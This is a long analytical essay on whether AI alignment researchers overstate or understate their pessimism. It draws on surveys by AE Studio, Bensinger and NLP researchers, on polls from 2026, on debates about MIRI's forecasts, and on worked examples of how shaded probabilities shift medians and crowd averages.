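By 2026 some people were becoming more hopeful, by the field's standards. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reported that more capable models were also better aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* called the usual reasons for optimism thin, and gave current models' inability to seize power as the main reason to trust them. But the piece also called it increasingly plausible that the first AIs to transform the economy would be rather stupid in many ways, which would leave time to use them for safety research. Even so, it described a p(doom) of 50% as "totally reasonable".

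Others had moved the opposite way. In *Have we already lost?* (2026), a writer in AI safety reported that they and others around them had become more pessimistic about the field's plan as it stood in 2024, though the writer also gave reasons for hope. A change in what the community rewards can't easily explain both shifts, unless it had started to reward different things in different people.

One commenter defended MIRI against the charge that events had turned out better than it predicted. The commenter wrote that MIRI had deliberately tried to think of everything that could go wrong, so of course reality hadn't produced all of it. This is a fair defense of a list of dangers, because a reader who becomes too pessimistic by treating every item as a forecast has misread the list. But it doesn't cover Yudkowsky's overall forecast, since someone can list every danger and still expect things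 to go well.

In April 2026 a LessWrong user called lc judged in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* that several points on Yudkowsky's list had aged badly. For example, Yudkowsky had argued that an AI able to solve the problems people want solved would also readily solve problems they don't want solved. lc replied that companies were spending billions of dollars to train models on particular skills, and that those skills improved much faster than the rest. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same models. He said they were very good at writing software, which speeds up AI development, and much worse at the conceptual research he thought alignment needed.

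Both men were reacting to real features of the models, and neither needed a social motive to reach his conclusion. lc withdrew one criticism after a commenter argued that it misread Yudkowsky, so at least some people in the debate conceded points in public.

Commenters also disagreed about who had predicted events better. One thought Christiano was only slightly ahead of Yudkowsky. Christiano had lost a bet on AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and now gave only a 40% chance to the slow takeoff he had once expected, in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Another replied that several people had shared Christiano's better predictions, and that following MIRI would have led the commenter to make bad ones. A third said that MIRI had never been committed to the view that takeoff would be fast.

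MIRI's supporters often say that AI companies' staff have an incentive to be deluded about alignment. Another commenter wrote that if they are so deluded, one would hope that MIRI could crush them in technical debates, yet people outside MIRI seemed to be performing better. MIRI's independence from the companies may get people to listen to it, but it still has to win the argument.

### Why gloomy about everything?

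Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, noticed that MIRI's pessimism extended to several questions that seemed separate. Yudkowsky and Soares were more pessimistic than the average alignment researcher about how close an AI's values must come to human ones for the future to go well, how society would respond, how suddenly AI would improve, whether easy alignment methods would work, and whether the field could usefully grow. Kwa saw three possible explanations: MIRI's "optimism dial" was set too low, everyone else's was set too high, or the views had a common cause that Kwa didn't know about.

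The pattern is less surprising than it looks, because anyone nearly certain of doom must be pessimistic about almost everything that could prevent it. If Kwa's five questions represent five independent ways things might turn out well, someone who gives each a 30% chance should put the chance that all five fail at only 17%. To reach a 95% chance of doom, they would have to give each one about 1%.

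Chance can also produce such a pattern. If a group has an even chance of being gloomier than average on each of five unrelated questions, it has one chance in 32 of being gloomier on all five. Among 32 such groups, one would probably be gloomier on all five by luck, and that group would become famous for its pessimism. Kwa acknowledged that MIRI wasn't gloomier on every possible question, so the pattern may partly reflect which questions people noticed.

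MIRI's views on technology don't fit well with the theory that it is simply too pessimistic about everything. Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to be able to build molecular machines far more powerful than living cells, and one commenter in 2026 described MIRI's people as techno-optimists who are confident that humanity will reach the stars if it doesn't kill itself first. If they have a general bias, it may be towards confidence. Christiano repeatedly called Yudkowsky's claims overconfident, and one of his examples was a mistaken prediction that physicists were wrong about the Higgs boson, which had nothing to do with pessimism. But Christiano also thought Yudkowsky tended to slide from "this won't be solved easily" to "this won't be solved", which would make him more pessimistic about many research agendas at once.

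Yudkowsky has said more than once that everyone else is too optimistic. Company incentives could make researchers too optimistic, and so could choosing problems because they will yield a paper, a habit he complained about in 2021. But neither explains why Christiano is more hopeful than MIRI about research while sharing much of its pessimism about society. Christiano wrote that in 2019 he had been 50–50 on whether humanity would rise to a new challenge of this size, and that COVID had lowered his confidence. He still put the risk from AI near 20%. If he were simply an optimist, he would presumably have been more hopeful about governments too.

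That leaves a missing common cause, which MIRI's peers might easily have overlooked. When Asya Bergal interviewed researchers who were optimistic about AI safety, many said they didn't understand MIRI's views well.

Yudkowsky's pessimism doesn't seem to depend mainly on a fast takeoff, which would leave little time for experiments, laws or training new researchers. In the 2021 discussion, he said it had become more plausible to him that AI would stay around an interesting level below superintelligence for a while, but added that it wasn't clear this helped. If a sudden takeoff had been his main reason for pessimism, he should have sounded more relieved.

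A better candidate is his belief that safety methods which work on weak AIs will fail on much stronger ones. In the same discussion, he used the technical difficulty of alignment to reject several hopes. He argued that coordination between governments could only gain time, which was little use without a way to align the AI. He also thought that more money would only produce more low-quality work, and that most current research was aimed at systems too weak to matter. This belief would explain three of Kwa's five cases: society's response, easy methods and the growth of the field. It doesn't explain his views on takeoff speed, and it bears only indirectly on how close an AI's values need to be to ours.

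Near-certainty is easier to reach when five hopes can all fail because of one shared assumption, but the whole forecast then depends on that assumption. If methods that work on weak AIs turn out to carry over reasonably well to stronger ones, Yudkowsky should also become more hopeful about governments and new researchers, even without news about either.

### Telling the explanations apart

The five explanations predict different behavior, at least in their pure forms.

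| Explanation of the pessimism | Anonymous answers | After a change of employer | When good news arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shading to gain credibility | More hopeful than signed ones | Public forecasts soon move towards what the new colleagues reward | People play it down in public but not in private |
| Optimists don't join | The same as signed ones | Forecasts stay put, and people who change their minds do so before they move | Those it convinces tend to leave, so the rest still look gloomy |
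| The case for doom has had more work | The same as signed ones | Forecasts drift slowly as people hear new arguments | It persuades people, if it reaches them |
| Attachment to past reasoning | The same as signed ones | Little change, especially in people with a long public record | People accept lucky breaks but resist signs that they reasoned badly |
| A shared assumption | The same as signed ones | No change without new evidence | Many forecasts move together if it bears on the assumption, and few move otherwise |

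Asking people for their forecasts anonymously can reveal only whether they were deliberately misstating their views. Someone who has come to believe a gloomy forecast because friends admired it will give the same answer anonymously.

The 2021 chat was a crude version of this test. Several anonymous invitees were less gloomy than Yudkowsky. One said his picture of an unreadable AI that would kill everyone was possible but "not very plausible", and another thought he underestimated the value of solving small problems. They may have been this candid only because they were anonymous, but one invitee, Steve Omohundro, said he was much more optimistic than Yudkowsky and was happy to have his name on it. Since nobody knows who the others were, nobody can compare what they wrote with what they said in public.

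The most interesting case of a researcher changing employer is Hubinger, who worked at MIRI in 2021 and still says publicly, now from Anthropic, that alignment is hard. If he had been pessimistic only to please his colleagues at MIRI, he would probably have stopped by now. However, his estimate of the risk of extinction is far more hopeful than MIRI's view. Without a dated series of his forecasts, we can't tell whether he ever fully agreed with MIRI, or whether and when he changed his mind.

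After writing about MIRI's pessimism, Kwa worked there for a while, then reported having "more nuanced views" and no longer feeling much like writing the puzzle up. Kwa may have heard better arguments at MIRI or come to sympathize with new colleagues, but the remark is too brief to tell which.

Good news is a better test if people say beforehand what would surprise them. Christiano asked for this in 2022. He argued that if the past 20 years had really supported Yudkowsky's intuitions, those intuitions should help Yudkowsky predict the future better than people who lacked them. He offered to compete on any questions Yudkowsky chose.

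Yudkowsky has made at least one such forecast. A prediction market from September 2022 is on whether, by the end of 2026, researchers will understand any useful pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. According to a commenter on lc's review, Yudkowsky bet the probability of a "yes" down to 25%. A "yes" would be good news about people's ability to read what AIs are thinking. A "no" would be harder to interpret, because it could also mean that the patterns are simple and familiar.

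## What researchers think their colleagues believe

If researchers give gloomier forecasts than they believe, they may mislead each other as well as the public. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group misjudge what most members believe.

In a 1993 study, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton students how comfortable they were with drinking on campus, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. On average, students thought others were more comfortable than they were. They could see each other drink without seeing each other's doubts. When Prentice and Miller followed students through a semester, the men's attitudes moved towards the norm they had wrongly imagined, but the women's didn't.

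Rewarding pessimism could have the same effect. If hopeful researchers sound gloomy in public because they think it makes them look serious, colleagues who take them literally will underestimate how much hope there is in the field. The researchers who do this know their own gloom is partly for show, but they have no particular reason to suspect anyone else's. Colleagues who discounted what they heard, as the listeners in Morris's model do, would avoid this mistake.

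Researchers who misjudge their colleagues' views could keep overstating their own pessimism even if nobody rewards it, because they only need to believe that their colleagues would think less of an optimist.

### AE Studio's survey

The best evidence on whether alignment researchers misjudge each other comes from AE Studio, a for-profit company that also works on alignment. In early 2024 it surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, recruiting nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong. *Survey for alignment researchers* was a Google Form meant to take 10 to 15 minutes, and AE Studio gave $40 to charity for each eligible participant.

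In the survey reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), participants rated statements of the form "I think X" on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Later they rated "I think the community believes X" on the same scale. One pair of statements was about whether alignment research is on track to solve alignment, and another was about whether the field will have made significant progress before AGI.

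Most participants didn't think the field was on track, and the most common answer was "somewhat disagree". They also doubted that current research covered the plausible approaches well, and more than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Yet they were significantly more hopeful about making progress before AGI than they expected the community to be. Their hope may have been modest, since Berg and colleagues wrote that researchers "actually are" hopeful but added that they were at least not pessimistic.

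These results are compatible, because a field can make a lot of progress without fully solving its problem. A researcher who gives a 70% chance of significant progress before AGI, but only a 15% chance of a full solution, should agree with one statement and disagree with the other. "On track" also describes the field's present course, which people may expect to change. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* says "We're not on track", but its writer denies being a doomer of Yudkowsky's kind.

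Berg and colleagues highlighted a gap between researchers' own beliefs and their predictions of their colleagues' beliefs on the question about progress, but not on whether the field was on track. For the claim about credibility, this means that any hidden optimism would be about whether the work will achieve something. The survey doesn't suggest that most researchers secretly think alignment is under control and pretend otherwise.

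### Who answered, and what the questions measured

A commenter on AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* had quit the survey halfway because it was long and asked about things that didn't interest them. They suspected that the people who finished it were mostly junior and not very involved. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the participants had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. It listed OpenAI, Anthropic and METR among their employers, and 18% of participants said they led or helped lead an alignment organization.

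The sample may still have leaned towards newcomers. AE Studio let eligible participants choose where their $40 went, and 37 of 93 chose AI Safety Camp, a program that helps people start in the field. One participant had heard about the survey in the camp's chat group while the camp's funding was in doubt, and wasn't sure they counted as an alignment researcher. This participant found in AE Studio's published data that about 55% of those who had published a paper supported a pause or slowdown, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't. A different mix of people could therefore have given noticeably different answers.

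The wording of the paired questions causes a subtler problem. Suppose 60% of researchers are hopeful and everybody knows it. If a survey asks whether they are hopeful themselves, 60% will agree and 40% will disagree. If it asks whether "the community as a whole" is hopeful, everyone may reasonably choose the middle option, since the community is split. The predictions will then look less hopeful than the actual answers, even though nobody has made a mistake. Berg and colleagues recognized that people could interpret such questions in different ways, and suggested asking respondents to predict the full spread of answers in future surveys.

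This could explain some of the gap on progress, but it can't easily explain another of AE Studio's results. Most participants did not expect AGI within five years, yet they generally predicted that their colleagues did. If they had chosen the middle option because opinion was divided, their predictions wouldn't have leaned toward the wrong answer.

The error about AGI may have caused some of the error about progress. Someone who thinks their colleagues expect AGI within five years will also assume those colleagues see little time for alignment research. They would then underestimate how hopeful their colleagues are, even if nobody in the field had ever exaggerated how hard alignment is.

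### What they got right

The participants were good at predicting which research their colleagues found promising. They correctly expected the most enthusiasm for evaluations and for interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. Next came practical methods such as adjusting a trained model or removing deception, then plans to have AI solve alignment, and finally theoretical work. So they weren't simply ignorant about their field. Researchers can see what their colleagues work on from papers, job advertisements and grants, but they have much less evidence of how hopeful those colleagues feel.

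The researchers also made some errors that had little to do with pessimism. They greatly overestimated how much the community valued high intelligence, and they thought it saw alignment work as incompatible with making AI more capable, though most of them didn't see it that way. In a companion survey of about 250 effective altruists, AE Studio found that participants expected the movement to rate AI risk among the most promising causes, but the participants themselves preferred global health and animal welfare.

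In all these cases, people believed their group roughly matched its popular image of clever people who expect AGI soon, worry about AI above all and distrust anyone who makes it more capable. A few prominent writers could create that image even if nobody were rewarded for agreeing with them. Some participants wrote that a few thought leaders had too much influence on the field. AE Studio also noticed that effective altruists' predictions resembled the priorities of the movement's large funders, so people may have inferred their colleagues' beliefs from what those funders supported.

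The effective altruists' predictions may have been more accurate than they looked. In the much larger EA Survey, the people most involved in the movement gave AI risk a higher priority than global poverty or animal welfare, just as AE Studio's participants had predicted. AE Studio replied that it had asked how promising each cause was, not how to divide resources between them. But if a survey reaches an unusual part of a community, participants' predictions about that community may be more accurate than the survey's own results. The same applies to the alignment researchers, and there is no comparable larger survey to check against.

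### A better way to ask

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) had already used a clearer method in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey of the field of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They asked participants whether they agreed with about 30 controversial statements, and what percentage of researchers in the field they thought would agree, with five ranges to choose from, such as 20–40%. Comparing the predicted percentage with the actual one avoids the ambiguity in AE Studio's wording and shows how large the error is.

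Michael and colleagues also defined the group whose views they were asking about as people who had written at least two papers for the field's main conferences and journals within three years. Of these, 327 completed the survey. The table gives some of the results.

| Statement | Average prediction | Actually agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough for practically any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |
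| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% |
| Anonymous peer review is worth some restrictions on sharing papers early | 51% | 63% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some real sense | 49% | 51% |

Participants made their largest error when predicting their colleagues' views on scaling, which had enthusiastic and famous supporters at the time. They apparently mistook how much they heard about the idea for how many people believed it. They predicted views on whether models could understand language much more accurately, and both sides of that dispute were easy to hear. The few participants who felt completely confident in their predictions were off by 21 points on average, slightly more than any other group.

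The second row shows an error in the opposite direction from the one AE Studio found. NLP researchers had a lower opinion of their field's work than they thought their colleagues did. Michael and colleagues suggested that critics might be less likely to speak in public, or that people might dismiss those who do as unrepresentative. If researchers can underestimate their colleagues' doubts in this way, an alignment survey could also reveal more pessimism than people expect.

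This survey had weaknesses too. The 327 participants were only about 5% of the people who qualified, 58% of them worked in the United States, and Twitter was the most common way they had heard about the survey. But an error of 30 points is hard to attribute entirely to who replied. To find out whether alignment researchers misjudge each other, someone could ask them for the chance of solving alignment by 2035, then for their guess at the median answer. The second question would need to specify whose median they are guessing, because Field found that safety researchers and academics give very different answers about AI risk.

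### Bensinger's prediction

In 2017, after talking with a researcher outside MIRI, Rob Bensinger of MIRI predicted how safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI would judge the risk from AI. He predicted that at least 80% of them would give a probability above 10% to the field failing to solve some technical safety problem and the future permanently losing much of its value as a result.

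He repeated the prediction in an online argument in 2021, then decided to test it. In May he sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. The first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity hadn't done enough technical safety research. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021) reports a median answer of 20% and a mean of about 30%. But of the 19 researchers who gave one of the five organizations as their employer, only 11 (58%) answered above 10%, well short of the 80% in his prediction.

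Bensinger thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but also that he should have been less confident. He overestimated his colleagues' pessimism, as one would expect from pluralistic ignorance. But his prediction failed only narrowly, because five of the eight researchers who didn't answer above 10% answered exactly 10%. If he had written "at least 10%" instead of "over 10%", he would have been right, since 16 of the 19 researchers (84%) gave such an answer.

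Chance could also have had a large effect on the result, because the sample was small. If 80% of these researchers held the view, 11 or fewer in a random sample of 19 would say so only about 2% of the time. But the 19 included people who worked on strategy or governance. Ten of the 15 technical researchers answered above 10%, and a random sample of 15 would give a result that low about 16% of the time. The sample also wasn't random, because people chose whether to answer. Nobody gave DeepMind as their employer, so the survey couldn't test that part of the prediction. Even if the prediction had clearly failed, that would have shown only that one person had misjudged the field.

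Someone else underestimated how pessimistic the respondents were. Bensinger let people guess the survey results before he published them, and one reader explained their reasoning under *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*. They expected a median of 6% and a mean of 14% on the first question, less than half the true figures. They had guessed that MIRI's staff would average 40% and everyone else 7%. Among people who named an employer, the actual averages were about 70% and 19%.

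Both errors might come from a tendency to assume that other people think as we do. Bensinger, who was very worried himself and worked with very worried people, guessed too high, while the reader, whose own answer was about 4%, guessed too low. That tendency can't explain AE Studio's result, in which hopeful people underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were.

Commenting on Bensinger's results, the reader was also surprised that the 44 people's typical answers were higher than most of the roughly 15 estimates the reader had seen before. If researchers had been exaggerating their pessimism in public, one would expect the public estimates to be higher than the survey's. But different people had made those estimates, about somewhat different outcomes, and Bensinger warned that some participants might have wanted to please him. He published the answers without names but had seen the names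 himself.

### Polls from 2026

More recent polls show what some people in the field believe, but not what they think their colleagues believe. CaML, a group interested in how AI will affect animals and possible digital minds, began a series of polls in June 2026. Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) explained in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* that people they talked to had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stood. For the second round, in July, they first put the statements to a panel of researchers that included Scott Alexander, then opened them to everyone on the EA Forum. According to CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, 14 panel members answered 14 polls in private on an 11-point scale.

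Comparing these private answers with the public ones on the forum wouldn't show whether researchers shade their answers in public, because different people gave the two sets of answers. A better test would be to ask the same people twice, once privately and once under their names.

The polls also show that optimists and pessimists can give the same answer to a short statement. One poll statement was that robust alignment requires intervention during pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training. Michael Dickens objected that no current approach was likely to work. Brazilek replied that people should choose "disagree" if they thought a completely new approach was necessary, or if they thought later training would be enough. A result of 70% disagreement could therefore mean that most respondents were optimistic or that most were pessimistic.

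*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* included the statement that research on s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) was making good progress and was on track. This was the statement most like AE Studio's question about being on track. Many of AE Studio's participants thought alignment was making good progress but was not on track. Someone who thought the same about s-risk research would have had no good way to answer. One forum user told CaML that their answers to many of the questions could range from strong agreement to strong disagreement, depending on the definitions.

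In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed people due to attend, and 59 agreed to let the organizers publish their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Most wanted the field to spend more effort on preventing people from using AI to seize power, and they leaned very slightly towards spending less on takeover by misaligned AI. The survey led to an argument about where the respondents' opinions had come from.

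A critic complained that the organizers had invited people who already shared a set of ideas and given them memos by prominent members of the group, several of which promoted work on human takeover. The organizers then polled the same people, the critic said, and announced that the field's leaders agreed. One organizer conceded that this could have had some effect, but thought that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda. The organizer added that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos were most prominent.

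If the organizers know when each person answered, they could check by comparing early answers with late ones. A difference would suggest that the memos influenced people, but not that anyone misreported a belief, because a good memo can change a reader's mind. The critic's point about the announcement applies whatever they find. People who read that the leaders of their field agree on something will probably overestimate how many of their colleagues share that view, especially if the critic is right that the people invited represent only about 30% of the field's thinking.

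### What a gap can't show

If a better survey confirmed that alignment researchers are more hopeful than their colleagues think, one explanation might be that researchers are rewarded for pessimism and so sound gloomier in public than they are. But colleagues could make the same mistake because pessimists write vividly while optimists stay silent, or because their impressions of the field are a few years out of date. Researchers' own accounts of exaggerating their pessimism would be more direct evidence, as would a finding that public and private forecasts differ most among those who most expect to be punished for optimism.

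The impression may well be out of date. AE Studio's survey is more than two years old, and since then Leike and others have argued publicly that alignment looks solvable. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported that fewer people now expect developers to have to get alignment right on the first try. If hopeful researchers were keeping quiet in 2024 because they thought they were alone, hearing respected colleagues express hope should have encouraged them to speak up. But researchers may also have become more hopeful because of how recent models behave, so a more optimistic public debate wouldn't prove that anyone had been hiding optimism.

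A view that is more common than researchers realize can still be wrong. In a 2022 survey, half of the NLP researchers thought that solving some important problems would require building explicit linguistic structure into AI systems, a larger share than respondents had predicted. Today's language models do very well without it. In early 2024, most of AE Studio's participants thought that AGI was more than five years away, and wrongly believed that their colleagues expected it sooner. If AI matches the researchers at AI companies in 2027, as the AI Futures Project predicts, the view they attributed to their colleagues will have been closer to the truth than their own.

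## How rewarded pessimism would change estimates of time to success

Nobody has measured whether alignment researchers skew their forecasts toward pessimism, or by how much. But invented numbers can illustrate how a modest change in one person's stated probability shifts their estimated time to success by many years, and how combining many people's answers in a survey affects that shift.

### From a probability to a number of years

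Suppose a researcher privately gives an agenda a 40% chance of success within ten years. To turn that into a median time to success, the point at which success becomes as likely as not, we need an assumption about how the chance is spread over time. The simplest is that an agenda that hasn't yet succeeded has the same chance of succeeding every year. Here a yearly chance of about 5% fits, because 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.6, which leaves a 60% chance of no success. That chance falls to 50% after about 14 years. For any probability *p* of success within ten years, the formula is:

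median in years = 10 × ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

If the researcher halves the odds in public, a 40% chance (odds of 2 to 3) becomes a 25% chance (odds of 1 to 3). The median rises to about 24 years, so a drop of 15 percentage points adds a decade. The number of years added by halving the odds depends heavily on the researcher's starting estimate.

| Private chance of success within ten years | Private median | Stated chance, with the odds halved | Median implied by the stated chance |
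| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 4 years | 67% | 6 years |
| 40% | 14 years | 25% | 24 years |
| 10% | 66 years | 5% | 128 years |

The pessimist in the last row has changed the probability by only five points, which few listeners would notice, but has added more than 60 years to the median.

The constant rate is a simplification. The yearly chance of success could rise, because research builds on earlier results and AI may do more and more of it. If it rose in proportion to the time elapsed, chances of 40% and 25% would imply medians of about 12 and 16 years, and the shading would add four years instead of ten. The yearly chance could also fall if researchers try the most promising ideas first. Some agendas may never work, and a researcher who gives an agenda a 45% chance of *ever* succeeding has no median to report. Comparing people's probabilities for a fixed date is therefore safer than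 comparing their medians.

### What pooling does

The method of combining forecasts also affects the estimate. If the three researchers in the table answer honestly, their average chance of success within ten years is 43%, and their median times to success average 28 years. If all three halve their odds, these figures become 32% and 53 years. Most of the extra years come from the one pessimist, so a survey that asks for dates would do better to report the middle answer, which rises from 14 years to 24.

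Larger surveys reduce random errors, which tend to cancel out, but not a bias that everyone shares. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) measures accuracy by the average squared error, which for a fixed quantity equals the square of the group's bias plus the variance of its average estimate.

Suppose the evidence as a whole supports a 40% chance, and researchers' honest estimates scatter around 40% with a standard deviation of 20 points. If their errors are independent, the average of 100 estimates will typically be off by about 2 points. If everyone also states a figure 15 points below their honest estimate, the average will be off by about 15 points, and asking 10,000 people will barely improve it. The average from 100 researchers would be about 25%, give or take 4 points, a range that looks precise but excludes 40%. If only a third of the researchers lowered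 their figures this way, the average would be 5 points too low.

A crowd's average estimate can be wrong even when nobody misreports their own. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) cites three experiments in which the average guess was off by 16.5% for the number of candies in a jar, 1.8% for the length of a paper strip and 28.4% for the number of pages in a book. So even if the field's average forecast turned out to be much too gloomy, that wouldn't show that anyone had misreported their estimate.

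The best guess in each of those experiments was within about 2% of the truth, but it is hard to know in advance which forecaster to follow instead of a survey. Davis-Stober and colleagues found that averaging a group's predictions is almost always better than relying on one member's, even when the members are biased. When they reanalyzed an experiment on sports betting, the crowd's predictions were biased and not very accurate, but still better than its members' individual predictions.

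Members of a panel drawn from a single community also tend to share errors, because they have read the same essays and argued with the same people. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, points out that the bias from shared information doesn't shrink as a crowd grows. If nobody in the example leans but any two researchers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of 100 estimates will typically be off by 11 points, about as much as the average of three independent estimates.

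The choice of panel can also bias estimates. One EA Forum post, *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask*, drew on researchers' public statements and described an estimate of 10–20% as among the lowest in serious circles. A commenter objected that people who appear on AI safety podcasts, or use the term p(doom) at all, are self-selected for higher estimates. Interviewing more such guests wouldn't correct this bias.

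Two surveys from around 2021 show how much the choice of respondents and questions may matter. In Bensinger's survey, the median estimate was a 30% chance that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what their deployers intended. Another survey, of people working on long-term AI risk, asked about existential catastrophe caused by AI in any way, including through misuse. Its median was 10%, although the broader question should, if anything, have produced a higher one.

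MIRI staff were 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, and 1 of 43 in the other. That explains only part of the difference, since people from other named employers in Bensinger's survey still had a median answer of 26%. Bensinger also noticed that the other survey's list of probabilities had fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem more normal.

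Discussion before a vote can spread one person's shading to everyone else. Suppose five researchers all privately believe 40%, but one shades their answer to 25%. If they answer separately, their average is 37%. If the one who shades speaks first and the others sincerely move halfway towards 25%, the average is 31%. The insincere answer has then lowered the average by nine points instead of three, and an anonymous vote afterwards wouldn't undo that. Davis-Stober and colleagues cite experimental evidence that when people see each other's predictions, their own become more alike and can become less accurate as a group.

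They also found that the most useful person to add to a group is the one whose errors differ most from everyone else's, and that this person may be less skilled than the other candidates. If 50 safety researchers give estimates that average 15 points too low and 50 engineers give estimates that average 10 points too high, the average of all 100 is only 2.5 points too low. But nobody knows the size of either group's bias, so whoever chooses the mix of people has a lot of influence over the answer.

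### When readers apply a discount

Some readers try to correct for pessimism in experts' estimates. In the 2023 discussion of Sempere's reasons for distrusting high estimates of AI risk, a commenter who worked at 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, put the existential risk from AI this century at around 5%. The commenter found the arguments of more worried experts persuasive but chose to "defer at a discount", partly because of concerns like Sempere's. They added that this probably rewards experts for giving more extreme figures, since readers who discount those figures will end up closer to what the experts believe. Someone replied that this incentive could exist but that they didn't see it happening.

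Suppose an expert's p(doom) is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and readers halve the odds that experts state. If the expert says 20%, readers will conclude 11%. An expert who expects the discount can say 33% instead, and readers will arrive at the expert's real estimate of 20%. But if readers notice the inflation and start dividing the odds by four, the expert has to say 50% to get the same result, and readers will conclude 6% from an expert who honestly says 20%.

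A reader who thinks researchers halve their odds of success in public will double the odds they state. This recovers the private estimate of a researcher who believes 40% and says 25%. But if a candid researcher says 40%, the reader will infer 57%, and a median time to success of 8 years instead of 14. The researcher can convey 40% to this reader only by saying 25%, so readers who correct for understatement can give candid researchers a reason to understate their odds.

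A LessWrong user called thebigmuscle described a related temptation, in which someone whose p(doom) is 10% might tell a friend whose p(doom) is 1% that it is 20%, hoping to move the friend closer to 10%. Someone replied that the friend could just as well say 0.1%. But thebigmuscle still felt that the more worried person had a stronger moral incentive to exaggerate, and had trouble saying why.

One possible reason is that small probabilities leave more room to exaggerate upwards than downwards. Suppose your estimate is 10%, your friend's is 1%, and each of you moves a quarter of the way towards the figure the other states. If you say 20% instead of 10%, your friend moves to 5.75% instead of 3.25%. If your friend says 0.1% instead of 1%, you move to about 7.5% instead of 7.75%. But this asymmetry disappears if people think in terms of odds, where 0.1% is a long way from 1%.

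A reader also has to know whether a speaker is more likely to overstate or understate an estimate. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Many people called this a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing before Anthropic's stock market listing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Readers who took it for marketing would lower the figure, but they should have raised it if Hubinger had softened it to avoid embarrassing his employer.

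Some figures may be too imprecise to adjust, in which case halving the odds would give a false impression of precision. Axios noted that inside an AI company, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Similarly, a commenter in the Sempere discussion suspected that people say 5% when they mean they can't rule something out, and asked why they chose 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 1,000.

### Does anyone admit to shading?

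The clearest first-person accounts describe people sounding less worried than they were. After Bensinger published his survey, one commenter recalled two conversations with people they thought high probabilities would put off. The commenter noticed afterwards that they had unintentionally given unusually low chances of transformative AI arriving within ten years or so. They had given their real answers to a 2020 survey of alignment and strategy researchers, but felt uneasy that these might make them or the community look weird, because they were giving 65% to things they expected reputable effective altruists to put at 10%.

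This is good evidence that the pressure exists, since the commenter was describing their own behavior and had little to gain by it. But the conversations were about when powerful AI would arrive, not how long alignment would take. Another commenter doubted that such pressure explained the high estimates in Bensinger's survey. If people understate their worries in public, anonymous surveys should generally give higher figures than public statements, but three earlier anonymous surveys gave notably lower figures than Bensinger's.

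Bensinger himself thought MIRI had more likely understated its worry than overstated it, which supports the same conclusion. So does MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, which urges people to say what they believe about the danger, "even (and perhaps especially)" if they work in AI policy. That advice makes sense only if people are holding back, though a pessimistic organization might easily assume that others secretly agree with it.

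Coxon wrote in his resignation post that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported. Samuel Marks, who leads work on scalable oversight at Anthropic, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, reports that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned. This is good evidence that he was sincere about his own fears. It is weaker evidence about what his colleagues said in private, because he could have sincerely misread them or remembered the most frightened people best. Forlini complained that the post gave no specific examples, and nobody can compare private remarks with public ones without knowing who made them.

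Testimony in the other direction is harder to find. One EA Forum commenter thought it wasn't uncommon for people to secretly consider AI risk "a load of nonsense" but say something more diplomatic among effective altruists. This would be the shading that critics describe, but the commenter was talking about other people. Somebody replied that skeptics may tone down their views inside the movement while believers tone theirs down outside it. Another participant, who leaned towards skepticism, said that effective altruists had mostly ignored their arguments but hadn't treated them unfairly.

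A writer who had just posted an optimistic idea about alignment on LessWrong said that posting it felt "slightly stressful". They imagined that people there might see suggesting that alignment could be fairly easy as a kind of betrayal, but weren't sure this was accurate. Several people thanked them for posting. One speculated about a motive for exaggeration unrelated to reputation. If AI companies are behaving recklessly, worried people might be tempted, perhaps unconsciously, to distort their estimates to compensate. The commenter didn't say they had done this themselves.

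*You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a safety researcher who was pretty sure that alignment would be solved by default. Whenever he said so, people asked whether he was really more than 99% sure, and whether the remaining 1% wasn't reason enough to keep working. The writer worried that such reactions make it harder for people in the field to change their minds. But the researcher still said what he believed, and the people who replied reportedly accepted his optimism for the sake of argument. They pressed him to keep working rather than to give gloomier forecasts.

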